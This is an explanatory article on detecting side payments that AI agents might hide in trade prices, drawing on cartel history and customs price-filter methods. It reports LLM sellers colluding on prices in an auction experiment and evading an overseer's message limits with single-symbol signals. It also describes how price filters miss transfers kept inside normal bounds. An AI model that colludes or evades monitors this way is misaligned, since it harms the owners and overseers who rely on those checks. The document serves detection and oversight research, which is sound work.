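# Detecting side payments hidden in the prices of trades between AI agents

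## How a price can carry a hidden payment

Two parties that trade with each other can move money between them by agreeing on the wrong price. Suppose one AI agent does a job worth $100 for another. If the buyer pays $130, the trade is over-invoiced, and the extra $30 passes to the seller without appearing anywhere as a transfer. If the buyer pays only $70, the trade is under-invoiced, and the seller has given the buyer $30 of value.

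An AI agent is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that searches, negotiates, orders and pays on behalf of a person or firm. Agents that work for different owners may have reasons to pay each other that the owners would not approve of, and an owner or a platform may forbid direct transfers or watch for them. Agents can get around these controls by mispricing a job. If one agent pays another $30 more than a job is worth, the extra $30 can be a side payment, a transfer of value that wins or rewards another party's cooperation and is separate from the price of what the two openly trade.

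To see the $30, an observer has to know about the $100. The price, or distribution of prices, with which the observer compares a trade is the benchmark. Ideally it equals the arm's-length price, the one that unrelated parties would agree on if each served its own interest. For a trade of *q* units at a unit price *p* (the value of the trade divided by its quantity) and a benchmark *b*, the apparent transfer from buyer to seller is

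*T* = *q* × (*p* − *b*),

and a negative *T* means that value moved from seller to buyer.

Honest prices also differ from the benchmark, because one seller is in a hurry, another does slightly better work, and a third bargains badly. The price is *p* = *b* + *s* + *e*, where *b* is the benchmark, *s* is the hidden transfer per unit and *e* is the honest variation. The observer sees only the sum of *s* and *e*. Price noise is the standard deviation of *e*. A price of $130 for the $100 job is three standard deviations above the benchmark if price noise is $10, but less than one if it is $40, so it stands out only in the first case. The normal range is the band around the benchmark within which an investigator lets prices pass, and a price filter is a rule that flags every trade outside it. Investigators developed this kind of comparison on customs records to find trade misinvoicing, which is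 giving a false price, quantity or description for goods that cross a border. The evidence from customs is far richer than the evidence available so far on AI agents.

### Why a colluding group needs side payments

Collusion is secret cooperation between parties who should be competing, at the expense of someone else. It usually requires some member of the group to give something up. Suppose two agents, A and B, are bidding for the same contract. If they compete, each expects a profit of $20. If B stays out, A can charge the customer more and expects $90. The pair's joint profit rises from $40 to $90, but B's falls from $20 to nothing, so B has no reason to stay out unless A pays it at least $20. A gains from any payment below $70. The over-invoiced job from the opening example would provide such a payment. If A buys that job from B for $130, B ends up $30 ahead and A keeps $60.

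Payments also discourage cheating. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, model a group of firms that cannot see one another's prices or sales. Each period, every firm sets a price, learns its own sales, reports a sales figure to the others and then makes a payment that the others divide equally. A firm that secretly undercuts the agreed price sells more, and if it reports honestly it also pays more, which removes the gain from undercutting. A firm could try to reduce its payment by underreporting its sales. If everyone knows total market demand, the firms can detect a false report because the reported sales don't add up to the total, and the group can punish all its members until the lying stops. False reports are harder to detect when demand fluctuates, but Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that truthful reports and collusive prices can still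 form an equilibrium, provided demand is not too volatile.

Their model follows the practice of real cartels, such as the one in citric acid, an additive for food, drinks and detergents. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2001) describes how it worked, largely from the members' own statements. From March 1991 to May 1995, the main producers fixed prices and divided up their worldwide sales: 32% for Haarmann & Reimer, 26.3% for Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), and so on down to 5% for the smallest. Each month the firms reported their tonnage to an executive's secretary in Basel. A firm that sold more than its quota one year had to buy product the next year from firms that had sold less than theirs.

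By November 1991 ADM had fallen far short of its quota and Haarmann & Reimer had oversold by a similar amount, so Haarmann & Reimer owed ADM a purchase of 7,000 tons. It was reluctant, but the chairman of the meetings, an executive of another member, Hoffmann-La Roche, told it that refusing would undermine the trust on which the cartel depended. Haarmann & Reimer gave way and, by ADM's count, bought almost 7,200 tonnes between 1992 and 1995. It later protested to the European Commission that this was less than 2% of its average annual sales. A third producer, Jungbunzlauer, denied that any compensation system had ever existed, but the Commission rejected the denial. The members also sold citric acid to one another for legitimate reasons, such as swaps, so the compensation purchases were mixed in with ordinary ones.

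This arrangement was common. Griffin (2000), an official in the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, listed compensation schemes among the usual features of international cartels. He gave the lysine cartel, whose members compensated each other through the same kind of purchase, as a typical example. Still, saying that cartels "need" such payments is a little strong as a general claim. *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books* (Leslie 2018), a legal study of sales between cartel members, cites a finding that a third of the cartels in one sample had formal compensation rules. Some cartels adjusted the next year's quotas instead of exchanging money.

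A purchase can move the same money as a bank transfer while looking like ordinary business. Cartels that operated legally in Europe between the wars didn't need this disguise. They simply fined members that oversold and passed the money to those that undersold. Leslie argues that once such agreements became illegal, a bare payment to a rival was dangerous because it left a paper trail and had no obvious innocent explanation.

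However, the citric acid case is a limited precedent for price screening. The Commission reports the settlement purchases in tonnes, which documents a transfer by volume but gives no evidence that the price was out of line. Such a transfer can work at the market price. If the cartel price is $100 and each member can produce at $60, a firm that buys from a rival instead of making the goods itself gives the rival $40 on every unit. A comparison with the market price would not detect this, because the firm pays the same $100 as outside customers.

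Other cases in Leslie's study did involve unusual prices. Members of the vitamins cartel that had sold more than their allotted share supplied product at cost to those that had sold less, and the buyers resold it at the inflated cartel price. In the 1920s Dow Chemical wanted to keep Alcoa, the aluminium producer, out of the market for magnesium. It offered Alcoa magnesium at 55 cents a pound, 20 cents below the prevailing price, and Alcoa accepted and stayed out. The discount, more than a quarter of the market price, was in effect a payment to Alcoa of 20 cents on every pound. Of these cases, the sale to Alcoa is closest to the opening example because the hidden payment was for staying away. Anyone who knew the going rate could have detected it from the price.

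### False invoices, distorted prices and bad bargains

An invoice for $130 on a job worth $100 can come about in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

The stated price may be a false declaration. For example, the invoice lists $130, but the buyer paid $100 or nothing. No extra money reached the seller, and the figure is meant to mislead a third party, perhaps a tax office or an owner who reimburses the agent's expenses. Anyone who can compare the invoice with the bank record will find the discrepancy without a benchmark price.

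A side payment can be hidden in a real payment at a distorted price. Suppose a job is worth $100, but the buyer and seller set the price at $130 so that an extra $30 changes hands. The invoice and the buyer's account both show $130, so the records agree, and the extra $30 can be detected only by comparing the price with what the job was worth.

The trade may also be an honest but bad bargain, in which the buyer did not know the going rate, negotiated poorly, or wanted the work done that afternoon. The invoice and payment again agree, and the price is again $30 too high. An observer cannot tell from this trade alone whether it is a bad bargain or a distorted price, because the difference lies in what the parties had agreed between themselves.

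Trade misinvoicing in the customs sense covers both false declarations and real payments at distorted prices. An importer who pays $100 for goods and declares $70 to save duty has made a false declaration. An importer who wants money abroad can have a foreign partner bill $130 for the same goods, and then pay the full $130. The customs form records the declared price in either case and does not by itself show which happened. A price filter will also flag a bad bargain, which is not misinvoicing.

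A disguised side payment between AI agents has to be a real payment at a distorted price, because a payment that never arrives rewards nobody. Where a platform logs the agents' payments, only part of the customs evidence therefore applies. Some of what customs screens catch is false paperwork, which a good payment record would expose without comparing prices to a benchmark. The remaining cases are those in which the paperwork is accurate but the price is distorted.

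### What agents buy, and what the records hold

Agents already spend money. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel discusses the case of an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 without buying it, but orders it anyway. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that trade in financial markets, some of them with real money. The shopping agent buys from a retailer and the trading agents send orders to a market, whereas in the $130 job the seller is also an agent. Agents have traded with each other on a small scale, for instance in Project Deal, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which agents haggled over employees' belongings.

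In the shirt case, three companies hold separate records. The retailer has the order that came through the user's account, the company that provides the agent has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. A monitor with access to all three could put together the amount, the date, the item, the two accounts and the instruction. That is much more than a customs officer has, but none of the records shows what the item was worth.

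It can also be hard to tell which agents made a trade. One odd price is weak evidence of a side payment, so an investigator will want every trade between the same two agents. But the retailer may recognise the company behind an agent without knowing which agent it dealt with, and the payment service may use a different label for the same customer. Work is under way to fill some of these gaps. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents, creates records that can show what information each participant received. In July 2026, Mark Warner introduced a bill in the US Senate that would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel points out in Fortune that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

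Ren and colleagues rank the evidence available on trading agents much as an auditor would, with the agent's own explanation lowest, its internal logs next, and confirmation from an exchange, a broker or a blockchain highest. They find that research on such agents seldom looks at the agents' books and records, and that no study records everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision. In an example they invented, an agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Outside confirmation settles a case like that, but it would not expose the $130 job, because the agent's books and the bank's would both show $130.

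### Collusion among language-model sellers

There is experimental evidence on whether language-model agents will collude, which is a separate question from whether they pay one another to do so. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market in which the five buyers and five sellers were all language models. In the main comparison, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an ask, at the midpoint of the two. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The experimenters had this exact benchmark because they chose the values, whereas no real market provides one.

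Each session ran for 30 rounds, and each agent could trade at most one lot per round. The sellers could send one another a message every round in ten sessions but not in another ten. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude. Another language model then read each seller's private reasoning, without the messages, and scored it for coordination from 1 (none) to 4 (high).

When sellers could send messages, the coordination scores rose, and asking prices stayed above $90 and drew closer together as the session went on. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The evidence from the prices at which trades took place is weaker. In further sessions, the experimenters added an overseer that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them, a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission any seller with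 poor margins, or both. Agrawal and colleagues report the following averages, with 95% intervals.

| Condition | Average trade price ($) | Sellers' total profit ($) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |
| Messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | 364.69 (258.27 to 481.24) |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 377.81 (200.40 to 592.63) |
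| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | 449.89 (325.88 to 578.95) |

The trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the two intervals overlap, and $90.52 is barely above the competitive price. Pressure from the chief executive had a much larger effect, which overwhelmed the overseer's. The cause of even that effect is uncertain, because Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers under threat may have independently refused to lower their prices.

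The profit column is more relevant to side payments. On average, the sellers who could talk earned less in total than those who could not, although these intervals also overlap. They asked for higher prices but seem to have sold fewer lots. Dividing total profit by the average margin over the $80 cost gives a very rough estimate of 43 lots per session out of a possible 150, against about 80 for the sellers without messages. Those who could talk had no way to send each other money, and the sellers did not trade among themselves. A seller that held out for a high price and found no buyer therefore got nothing from those that did find one, which is B's position in the contract example before A offers to pay. The experiment did not test whether a payment channel would have helped the sellers stick to high prices.

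In one experiment, an overseer read the sellers' messages, and once it found clear collusion, the experimenters limited all messages to five characters. Coordination and prices fell, but some sellers kept signalling with a single "~" or "↓", which a rival could take to mean "hold the price" or "lower it". Reading the agents' stated reasoning is not enough either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine language models that faithful reasoning and competitive pricing do not go together, which is a reason to look at the prices themselves.

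The auction experiment shows sellers colluding on the price they charge outsiders, but not using prices to pass money to each other. Ghaemi's survey of the field, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, does discuss side payments. It argues that where producers' costs differ, agents could arrange for high-cost firms to compensate low-cost firms for not undercutting them. The survey presents this as something agents are capable of and cites no instance of it. It also says that sellers in the auction experiment took turns to win, which the results published by Agrawal and colleagues do not describe, so its account of what agents have already done needs some caution. Since neither source documents AI agents hiding a side payment in a price, the idea that they might do so rests for now on what human cartels did and on the readiness of language-model sellers to coordinate once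 they can talk.

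## Flagging abnormal prices in customs data

In the customs literature, an abnormal price is a unit price outside the normal range of a price filter. The label describes only how a price compares with other prices. An honest sale of unusually high-quality goods or a typing error can produce an abnormal price, while a small hidden transfer can leave the price within the normal range.

### From paired records to price filters

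Early searches for misinvoicing compared two countries' records of the same trade. Jagdish Bhagwati did this for Turkey in a 1964 article. Suppose Italian customs record machinery worth $100 leaving for Turkey, and Turkish customs record it arriving at $70. If neither timing nor classification explains the difference, the Turkish importer has probably understated the price to save duty. In *Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control*, Bhagwati (1978) describes how he compared Turkey's import records for 1960 and 1961 with the records of five trading partners and found gaps that he could explain only by under-invoicing. The gaps appeared mainly in manufactures, especially machinery, which makers often build to order, so customs officers rarely have a standard price to check it against. One-of-a-kind jobs that one AI agent commissions from another also rarely have a standard price.

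Comparing two countries' records fails if the buyer and seller agree on one false price and both declare it. A price filter can still catch them, because it compares the declared price with the prices of similar goods and needs only one country's records. Philip Hong and Simon Pak list this among the filter's advantages in a chapter of the WCO's *Illicit Financial Flows via Trade Mis-invoicing* (2018), a study by the World Customs Organization, the international body of customs administrations. It is also why the filter, and not the comparison of records, suits two AI agents whose books agree on $130 for a $100 job. (A later chapter of the report credits Bhagwati's 1964 article with the price filter, but his own account mentions only the comparison between countries.)

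Pak and John Zdanowicz, both professors of finance, developed filters for detailed US trade records in the early 1990s. Pak and Zdanowicz used twelve months of trade to calculate price quartiles for each product group in a 1994 article, which Hong and Pak summarise in the WCO report. They treated the middle half of prices, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as normal. They also tried a range from 50% below the average price to 50% above it, and used it to estimate that mispriced trade had cost the US government $28.6 billion in tax in 1992 and $33.1 billion in 1993.

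Florida International University, where Zdanowicz worked, attributes the quartile rule in one of his studies to 1994 US tax regulations on transfer pricing, the prices that parts of one company charge each other. Those regulations concern how much tax a company owes, not whether two traders have hidden a payment.

Pak and Zdanowicz (2002), in *U.S. Trade with the World*, estimated the federal tax lost in 2001 through over-invoiced imports and under-invoiced exports. The total was more than $50 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tax Evaders Use False Import, Export Prices*. The abnormal prices included Chinese toilet paper at $1,873 a pound and prefabricated buildings bound for Trinidad at $1.20 each. Almost any filter would catch prices this extreme, but a mistyped quantity could also produce them.

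### The calculation

An analyst first groups trades in the same product. Customs data make this fairly easy because declarations carry a code from the Harmonized System, an international classification of goods. In another chapter of the WCO report, Matthew Salomon of Global Financial Integrity, a research organisation, applied the filter to more than 7.5 million South African import records. He grouped trades only if they shared an eight-digit product code, a year and a unit of measurement, which gave 40,737 groups. Separating the years kept inflation out of the comparison.

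Next, the analyst calculates unit prices and drops records without a quantity. In US import data for 2016, Hong and Pak lost about a fifth of the total value this way. They also had to use public records, many of which combine several transactions, so the average can hide an extreme price. If a record combines one $130 job with nine $100 jobs, its unit price is $103.

The analyst then sets a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* for each group and flags every trade priced below *L* or above *U*. The last step is to add up the amounts by which the flagged trades miss the bounds. For a trade of *q* units at a unit price *p*, the amounts are

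over-invoiced amount = *q* × (*p* − *U*), if *p* is above *U*;

under-invoiced amount = *q* × (*L* − *p*), if *p* is below *L*.

Trades within the normal range count as zero.

Suppose agents have bought translations from other agents in ten separate trades. One invoice is for ten documents at $820, a unit price of $82 that reflects a bulk discount. The other nine invoices are for one document each, at $90, $94, $97, $99, $101, $104, $108, $113 and $130. The $130 price includes a $30 side payment on a job worth $100. None of the other prices includes a side payment.

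The quartiles are $94, the median of the five lowest prices, and $108, the median of the five highest, though other conventions for calculating quartiles give slightly different figures. The filter uses the quartiles as bounds and flags four of the ten trades. Two are below the lower bound, by $12 and $4 a document, and two are above the upper bound, by $5 and $22. The $12 gap is on an honest bulk order of ten documents, so the under-invoiced amount is 10 × $12 + $4 = $124. The over-invoiced amount is $5 + $22 = $27. The total of $151 is five times the real transfer, and $120 of it comes from the bulk order.

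Other common rules give very different results for the same ten trades. One sets the bounds one standard deviation above and below the average price, which is $101.80 here. Another sets them 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) below the lower quartile and above the upper quartile.

| Rule for the bounds | Normal range ($) | Trades flagged | Apparent misinvoicing ($) |
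|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper quartile | 94 to 108 | 4 | 151 |
| One standard deviation either side of the average | 88.52 to 115.08 | 2 | 80 |
| 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles | 73 to 129 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% either side of the average | 50.90 to 152.70 | 0 | 0 |

None of these totals is close to $30. The rule with 1.5 interquartile ranges flags only the right trade, but it counts just $1 of the side payment because it includes only the amount above the upper bound of $129.

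The formula always understates the transfers it catches. If the benchmark is *b*, an over-invoiced trade transfers *q* × (*p* − *b*), but the filter counts only *q* × (*p* − *U*). It also misses every transfer that keeps the price within the bounds. An order for 1,000 documents at $105 each could carry a side payment of $5,000 without any of the four rules flagging it. But honest trades outside the bounds increase the total, so Hong and Pak recommend treating it only as a first approximation.

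### What the filter reports when everyone is honest

The effect of the bounds is clearest in a market with no misinvoicing, where every flag is a false positive. Suppose honest prices follow a normal distribution around a benchmark of $100, with price noise of $10. The table gives the share of trades each rule flags, the average amount it counts as misinvoicing per trade, and, in the last column, the amount it would count for a single trade at $130.

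| Rule for the bounds | Normal range ($) | Honest trades flagged | Apparent misinvoicing per honest trade ($) | Amount counted at $130 ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper quartile | 93.26 to 106.74 | 50% | 2.98 | 23.26 |
| One standard deviation either side of the average | 90 to 110 | 32% | 1.67 | 20.00 |
| 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles | 73.02 to 126.98 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 3.02 |

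Quartile bounds flag half of all trades by definition, even if every trader is honest. In this market, they give an estimate of misinvoicing equal to 3% of the value of trade when there is none, and the estimate would rise to 12% if price noise were $40. A total calculated from quartile bounds therefore partly measures how much honest prices vary. Wider bounds nearly remove this error, but they also miss a $25 side payment.

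Real customs data show the same sensitivity. In their chapter of the WCO report, Yeon Soo Choi, Etim Ibok and Frank Kalizinje applied five sets of bounds to one unnamed country's import records for 2012 to 2014. Apparent misinvoicing was 13% of the value of imports with bounds at the 1st and 99th percentiles, 23% with the 5th and 95th, 37% with the 10th and 90th, 85% with the 20th and 80th, and 122% with the 25th and 75th. Most of the increase came from under-invoicing, which rose from 1% of the value of imports to 88%.

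The total can exceed the value of trade because the formula multiplies the price gap by the quantity. A single low-priced entry with a large quantity can therefore add far more than its declared value. In US export data for 2016, Hong and Pak found a record of one million gas turbine engines sent to France at $1 each. The lower quartile price for such engines was $181,987, so this record, with a declared value of $1 million, added $182 billion to the estimate. That was half of all the under-invoicing that the filter reported for US exports that year. Hong and Pak think the quantity was a data error and recommend checking the export documents.

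### Outliers, logarithms and small groups

The filters in these examples calculate their bounds from the same trades they test, so a mispriced trade can shift the bounds and become harder to detect. Without the $130 trade, the standard deviation in the translation example would be $9.38 instead of $13.28, and the upper bound one standard deviation above the average would be $108.05 instead of $115.08. Hong and Pak point out that customs officers can avoid this by leaving the suspected trader's records out of the calculation. That does not help much if many traders misprice in the same direction.

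Analysts often remove extreme prices before setting the bounds so that errors like the turbine record don't distort the result. Salomon screened the South African data three times, removing first the groups that were too small or had too little variation in price, then extreme prices within each group, and then extreme prices across all groups. He acknowledges that the last two screens may have deleted real mispricing along with the errors, although his main findings about risk were similar without those screens. Removing extreme prices can be a problem for an investigator looking for side payments, because the prices that hide the largest payments may be among the first removed.

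Analysts also commonly take the logarithm of each price before checking for outliers. Prices cannot fall below zero but can rise to many times their usual level, so bounds at equal dollar distances from the middle often fit them badly. *Outlier Detection*, a guide to checking fisheries trade statistics, gives an example in which the quartiles of a set of unit prices are 1.167 and 1.788. The bounds lie five interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles, at −1.938 and 4.893. Since no price is negative, this filter could never flag an under-invoiced trade.

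On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so half the benchmark is as far below it as double the benchmark is above it. Applying the same rule to the logarithms of those quartiles and converting back gives bounds of about 0.14 and 15.1. The filter can now detect very low prices, but it flags a high price only if that price is more than eight times the upper quartile. Salomon used logarithms so that deviations would be proportional. Hong and Pak consider a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of prices follow a bell curve, more reasonable than a normal one. Taking logarithms doesn't affect bounds set at the quartiles themselves, because it leaves the prices in the same order.

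Small groups give unreliable bounds because each bound depends on only a few trades. If honest prices again have price noise of $10, the standard error of the upper quartile (roughly, how far it typically lies from its true value) is about $4.30 in a group of ten trades and $1.40 in a group of 100. For the bound 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, the standard error in a group of ten is almost $11, so a bound that should be $127 could easily be $116 or $138.

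Bounds measured in standard deviations can fail completely in small groups of trades. An extreme price shifts the average and raises the standard deviation, so no price in a group of *n* trades can lie more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the average. For ten trades the limit is 2.85, so a rule that flags prices more than three standard deviations from the average would not flag even a $1 million invoice.

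Salomon therefore dropped groups with fewer than five trades, and Choi, Ibok and Kalizinje dropped product codes with fewer than ten. For a second country's exports, that rule and the removal of records with missing or suspect quantities left only 5,740 of 24,577 records. Such minimums leave trades in rare products unchecked. Trades between AI agents may have the same problem, because the agents' jobs have no equivalent of a customs code and may be hard to sort into groups of even ten similar trades.

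Repeated flags can be informative even when a single flag is not. If prices are honest, each trade has a 1 in 4 chance of being above the upper quartile, and two independent trades have a 1 in 16 chance of both being above it. Hong and Pak calculate that the chance of more than half of 100 trades being above it is 1 in 47 million. They conclude that a trader with such a record is very likely mispricing, unless its products belong at the expensive end of their category. That exception would matter for agents too, because an agent that does better work than its competitors may honestly charge more every time.

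### Current guidance

The World Customs Organization presents the filter as a way to choose trades for inspection. In 2016, the G20 group of large economies asked it to study illicit flows of money through misinvoicing. The executive summary of its report concludes that estimates of the total are "not sufficiently robust" and recommends using them only to compare risk between products, countries and periods. The advice on individual trades allows customs authorities to keep a database of past prices, but only to assess risk alongside other information. Before rejecting a suspicious price, an officer must make enquiries and give the importer a chance to justify it.

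WCO News' *Wrap-up of the WCO Conference on Illicit Financial Flows and Trade Mis-Invoicing* (2018) describes combining the filter with the comparison between countries and investigating the trades that both methods flag. Evidence that the two methods agree is mixed. Salomon classed a South African import product as risky if its apparent under-invoicing and its tariff were both above average, and the methods gave the same result for 4,227 of 4,989 products. But both tests used nearly the same tariff condition, so some of the agreement came from low-tariff products that neither test could class as risky. Hong and Pak compared the methods on US trade and found that they produced different lists of risky products and countries.

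Some customs authorities can check payments as well as prices. According to WCO News, the Korea Customs Service starts investigations by comparing declarations with records of foreign exchange transactions. This can expose false declarations, but not distorted prices that were actually paid.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, wants countries to estimate their illicit financial flows for one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and its *Methodological Guidelines to Measure Tax and Commercial Illicit Financial Flows* (2021) include the price filter among the methods. UNCTAD warns that bounds calculated from the trades themselves will always label some prices abnormal, and it recommends using independent market prices where possible, as a study of Swiss gold imports did. It also recommends narrow product groups and short periods. Crude oil ranged from $56 to $110 a barrel in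 2014, for example, so a single normal range for the whole year would have been of little use. UNCTAD wants trade specialists to help choose the width of the range and to examine the documents behind suspicious trades.

The refined filter can still flag legitimate prices, such as those in long-term contracts, and differences in quality remain a problem even at the most detailed level of classification. In Hong and Pak's data, a single ten-digit US code for miscellaneous blood products covered import prices from $1.03 to $2,445,635 a kilogram. Nastav adds in *Tax and Commercial Illicit Financial Flows*, a set of UNCTAD training slides, that the filter does not capture wrongly recorded quantities. An agent that pays for 13 documents at $100 each but receives only ten has transferred an extra $300 at a normal price per document.

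The guidelines came out as a draft for testing, and an undated UNCTAD presentation still lists them as a draft. According to UNCTAD, fourteen countries, including Ghana, South Africa and Uzbekistan, have taken part in pilot tests of the wider set of methods. The price filter is one of the six methods in a later UNCTAD collection of case studies.

UNCTAD's training exercise *Price Filter Method* takes students through a version that uses standard deviations. They remove outliers, calculate a weighted average price for each day, set the bounds and add up the shortfalls below the lower bound. Then they work out how many of the exports went through companies in tax havens, and consider whether underpricing by those exporters has lowered the average and the bounds. If it has, the lower bound is too low and many under-invoiced trades will pass as normal. Finally, students identify another source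 of prices they could use instead.

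## Choosing the benchmark

Any error in the benchmark passes directly into the estimated transfer, *T* = *q* × (*p* − *b*). If the benchmark is $10 too high, the $30 side payment on a $100 job looks like $20, and every honest $100 job looks $10 too cheap. More data doesn't correct this error, because it shifts every comparison in the same direction, whereas random variation in honest prices averages out over many trades.

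The right benchmark is the arm's-length price, but nobody can observe it directly, so investigators use substitutes: a quote from an outside market, the prices of other trades, the trading partner's record, the seller's cost plus a margin, or a statistical estimate of a "fair price".

### Market quotes

Commodity exchanges and trade associations publish prices for standard products such as refined gold. Suspected traders usually have little influence on these prices, so their mispricing does not distort the benchmark. But the analyst has to assume that the traded goods match the quoted product, or adjust for the difference.

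A study of Swiss imports shows how much can depend on the adjustment. Mehrotra and Carbonnier (2021), in *Abnormal pricing in international commodity trade*, examined customs records of individual shipments from 2011 to 2017. Most of the gold arrived as doré, rough bars from the mines that contain silver and other metals as well as gold. The London market publishes daily prices for refined gold and silver, but doré can be anything from 2.8% to 95% gold, and Swiss customs does not record the purity of a shipment. Mehrotra and Carbonnier therefore took the typical range of purity for each exporting country from a commercial database of 652 mines. For each country and day they calculated two benchmarks:

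highest benchmark = gold price × highest gold content + silver price × lowest silver content;

lowest benchmark = gold price × lowest gold content + silver price × highest silver content.

They then allowed a further 5% in either direction for transport, insurance, production costs and contract terms. They left out shipments under one kilogram, which might have been jewellery.

From 2012 to 2017, Switzerland imported gold worth CHF 483 billion. The filter found CHF 21.7 billion of undervaluation, or 4.5% of the imports' value, and only about CHF 18 million of overvaluation. The undervalued amount ranged from CHF 8.7 billion in 2013 to CHF 0.9 billion in 2016. If the low prices were deliberate, they moved value from the foreign sellers to the Swiss buyers. However, Mehrotra and Carbonnier point out that small-scale miners may lack the bargaining power to get the London price, and that the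 customs data do not show whether buyer and seller belong to the same company. They offer the result as a guide for auditors, not as proof of fraud.

*Abnormal Pricing in International Commodity Trade* (Carbonnier and Mehrotra, 2019), an earlier version of the study, compared the same imports with the London price of refined gold, using a 40% band and no adjustment for purity. It put apparent undervaluation at CHF 82.2 billion, or 17% of imports. Narrowing the band to 5% would by itself have raised that figure, so the purity adjustment must account for more than the entire fall to CHF 21.7 billion in the later version. Most of the original estimate seems to have been the ordinary difference in value between rough bars and pure gold.

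The adjustment also makes the filter easier to evade. Suppose refined gold costs CHF 40,000 a kilogram and a country's bars are 60% to 90% gold. Ignoring the silver, the two benchmarks are CHF 24,000 and CHF 36,000, and the 5% allowance widens the normal range to CHF 22,800 to CHF 37,800. A dealer could declare a kilogram of the purest bars, worth CHF 36,000, at CHF 23,000 without being flagged. The range is wider still for countries that export gold but do not mine it, because Mehrotra and Carbonnier had to use the lowest and highest purity found anywhere in the world. Recording each bar's purity would eliminate most of this extra range. The same problem arises in trades between AI agents whenever the quality of the work varies and nobody records it.

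### Benchmarks taken from the trades themselves

Cocoa and coffee have published daily prices too, but beans from different regions sell for very different amounts, and the customs records do not identify the type of bean. Mehrotra and Carbonnier therefore used the quartiles of the import prices instead, calculated separately for each product, source country and year. They also compared Swiss import totals with the exports to Switzerland that other countries reported, plus 10% for shipping and insurance. All amounts in the table are in millions of Swiss francs.

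| Imports | Benchmark | Total value | Undervalued | Overvalued | Swiss imports minus partners' exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 2012–17 | London prices, adjusted for purity | 482,857 | 21,726 (4.5%) | 18.4 (under 0.01%) | +218,033 |
| Cocoa, 2011–17 | Quartiles | 925 | 44.7 (4.8%) | 15.6 (1.7%) | +766 |
| Coffee, 2011–17 | Quartiles | 4,355 | 128.9 (3.0%) | 104.1 (2.4%) | +2,471 |
| Refined copper, 2011–17 | None (only 359 shipments) | 30 | – | – | −18,003 |

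The undervalued shares for gold and cocoa are similar, but they mean different things because the gold bounds came from outside the data, while the cocoa bounds were quartiles of the cocoa trades themselves. The gold estimate could have been zero if every importer had paid a fair price, and the filter could have caught most importers if they had all underpaid by half. Quartiles flag some trades even if every price is fair. They also can't reveal mispricing that everyone shares. If every exporter in Ghana had cut its declared price by 20% for a year, the quartiles would have fallen by 20% too, and the same shipments would have been outside them.

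Mehrotra and Carbonnier therefore use the cocoa and coffee figures only to suggest where to look. Ghana, with CHF 6.2 million of undervalued cocoa, and Ecuador, with CHF 4.3 million, rank highest. Even this ranking is uncertain, since a country that sells more cocoa, or beans of more varied quality, tends to have a larger total. Swiss traders told them that the high prices probably reflected demand for premium beans from makers of luxury foods.

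A benchmark taken from the trades is only as reliable as their prices, and Brazilian soya exports are an extreme case. *Statistical methodology to estimate BEPS-related financial flows or tax-related illicit financial flows* (Amaral and Barcarolo, 2020) describes how two tax auditors tried to measure the profits leaving Brazil. (BEPS is "base erosion and profit shifting", which means moving profits to places with low taxes.) In the arrangement they suspected, a Brazilian exporter sells its beans below the market price to a shell company in a tax haven. The shell company resells them at the market price to a real trading company and keeps the difference, while the beans travel straight to the customer.

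Brazilian soya sells at the Chicago futures price plus a premium that the exporter and buyer negotiate. The auditors wanted to build their benchmark from these two parts but could find no public record of past premiums, so they used a three-day moving average of the export prices, with bounds one standard deviation on either side. For 2017 to 2019, they found $504 million of under-invoicing in exports of $53.7 billion, or 0.9%. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because about a sixth of honest trades fall more than one standard deviation below the average.

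A larger error probably runs the other way. According to Amaral and Barcarolo, around 99% of export transactions went through intermediaries in low-tax jurisdictions. By value, their figures for 2017 to 2019 show 89% going through intermediaries in such jurisdictions and 99.7% through an intermediary in some third country. If these intermediaries generally underpaid, the average price was too low, and the filter counted only exports that were cheap even compared with that average. Exports with no intermediary might have provided a cleaner benchmark, but they were worth just $150 million.

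Amaral and Barcarolo took the gap between the average export price and the Chicago price to be the premium. This method can hide what they were looking for. Suppose the Chicago price is $350 a ton and an unrelated buyer would pay a premium of $40, for a total of $390, but the shell companies pay only $375. An analyst who infers the premium from the export prices will conclude that it is $25 and that $375 is a normal price, and will miss the $15 a ton underpayment.

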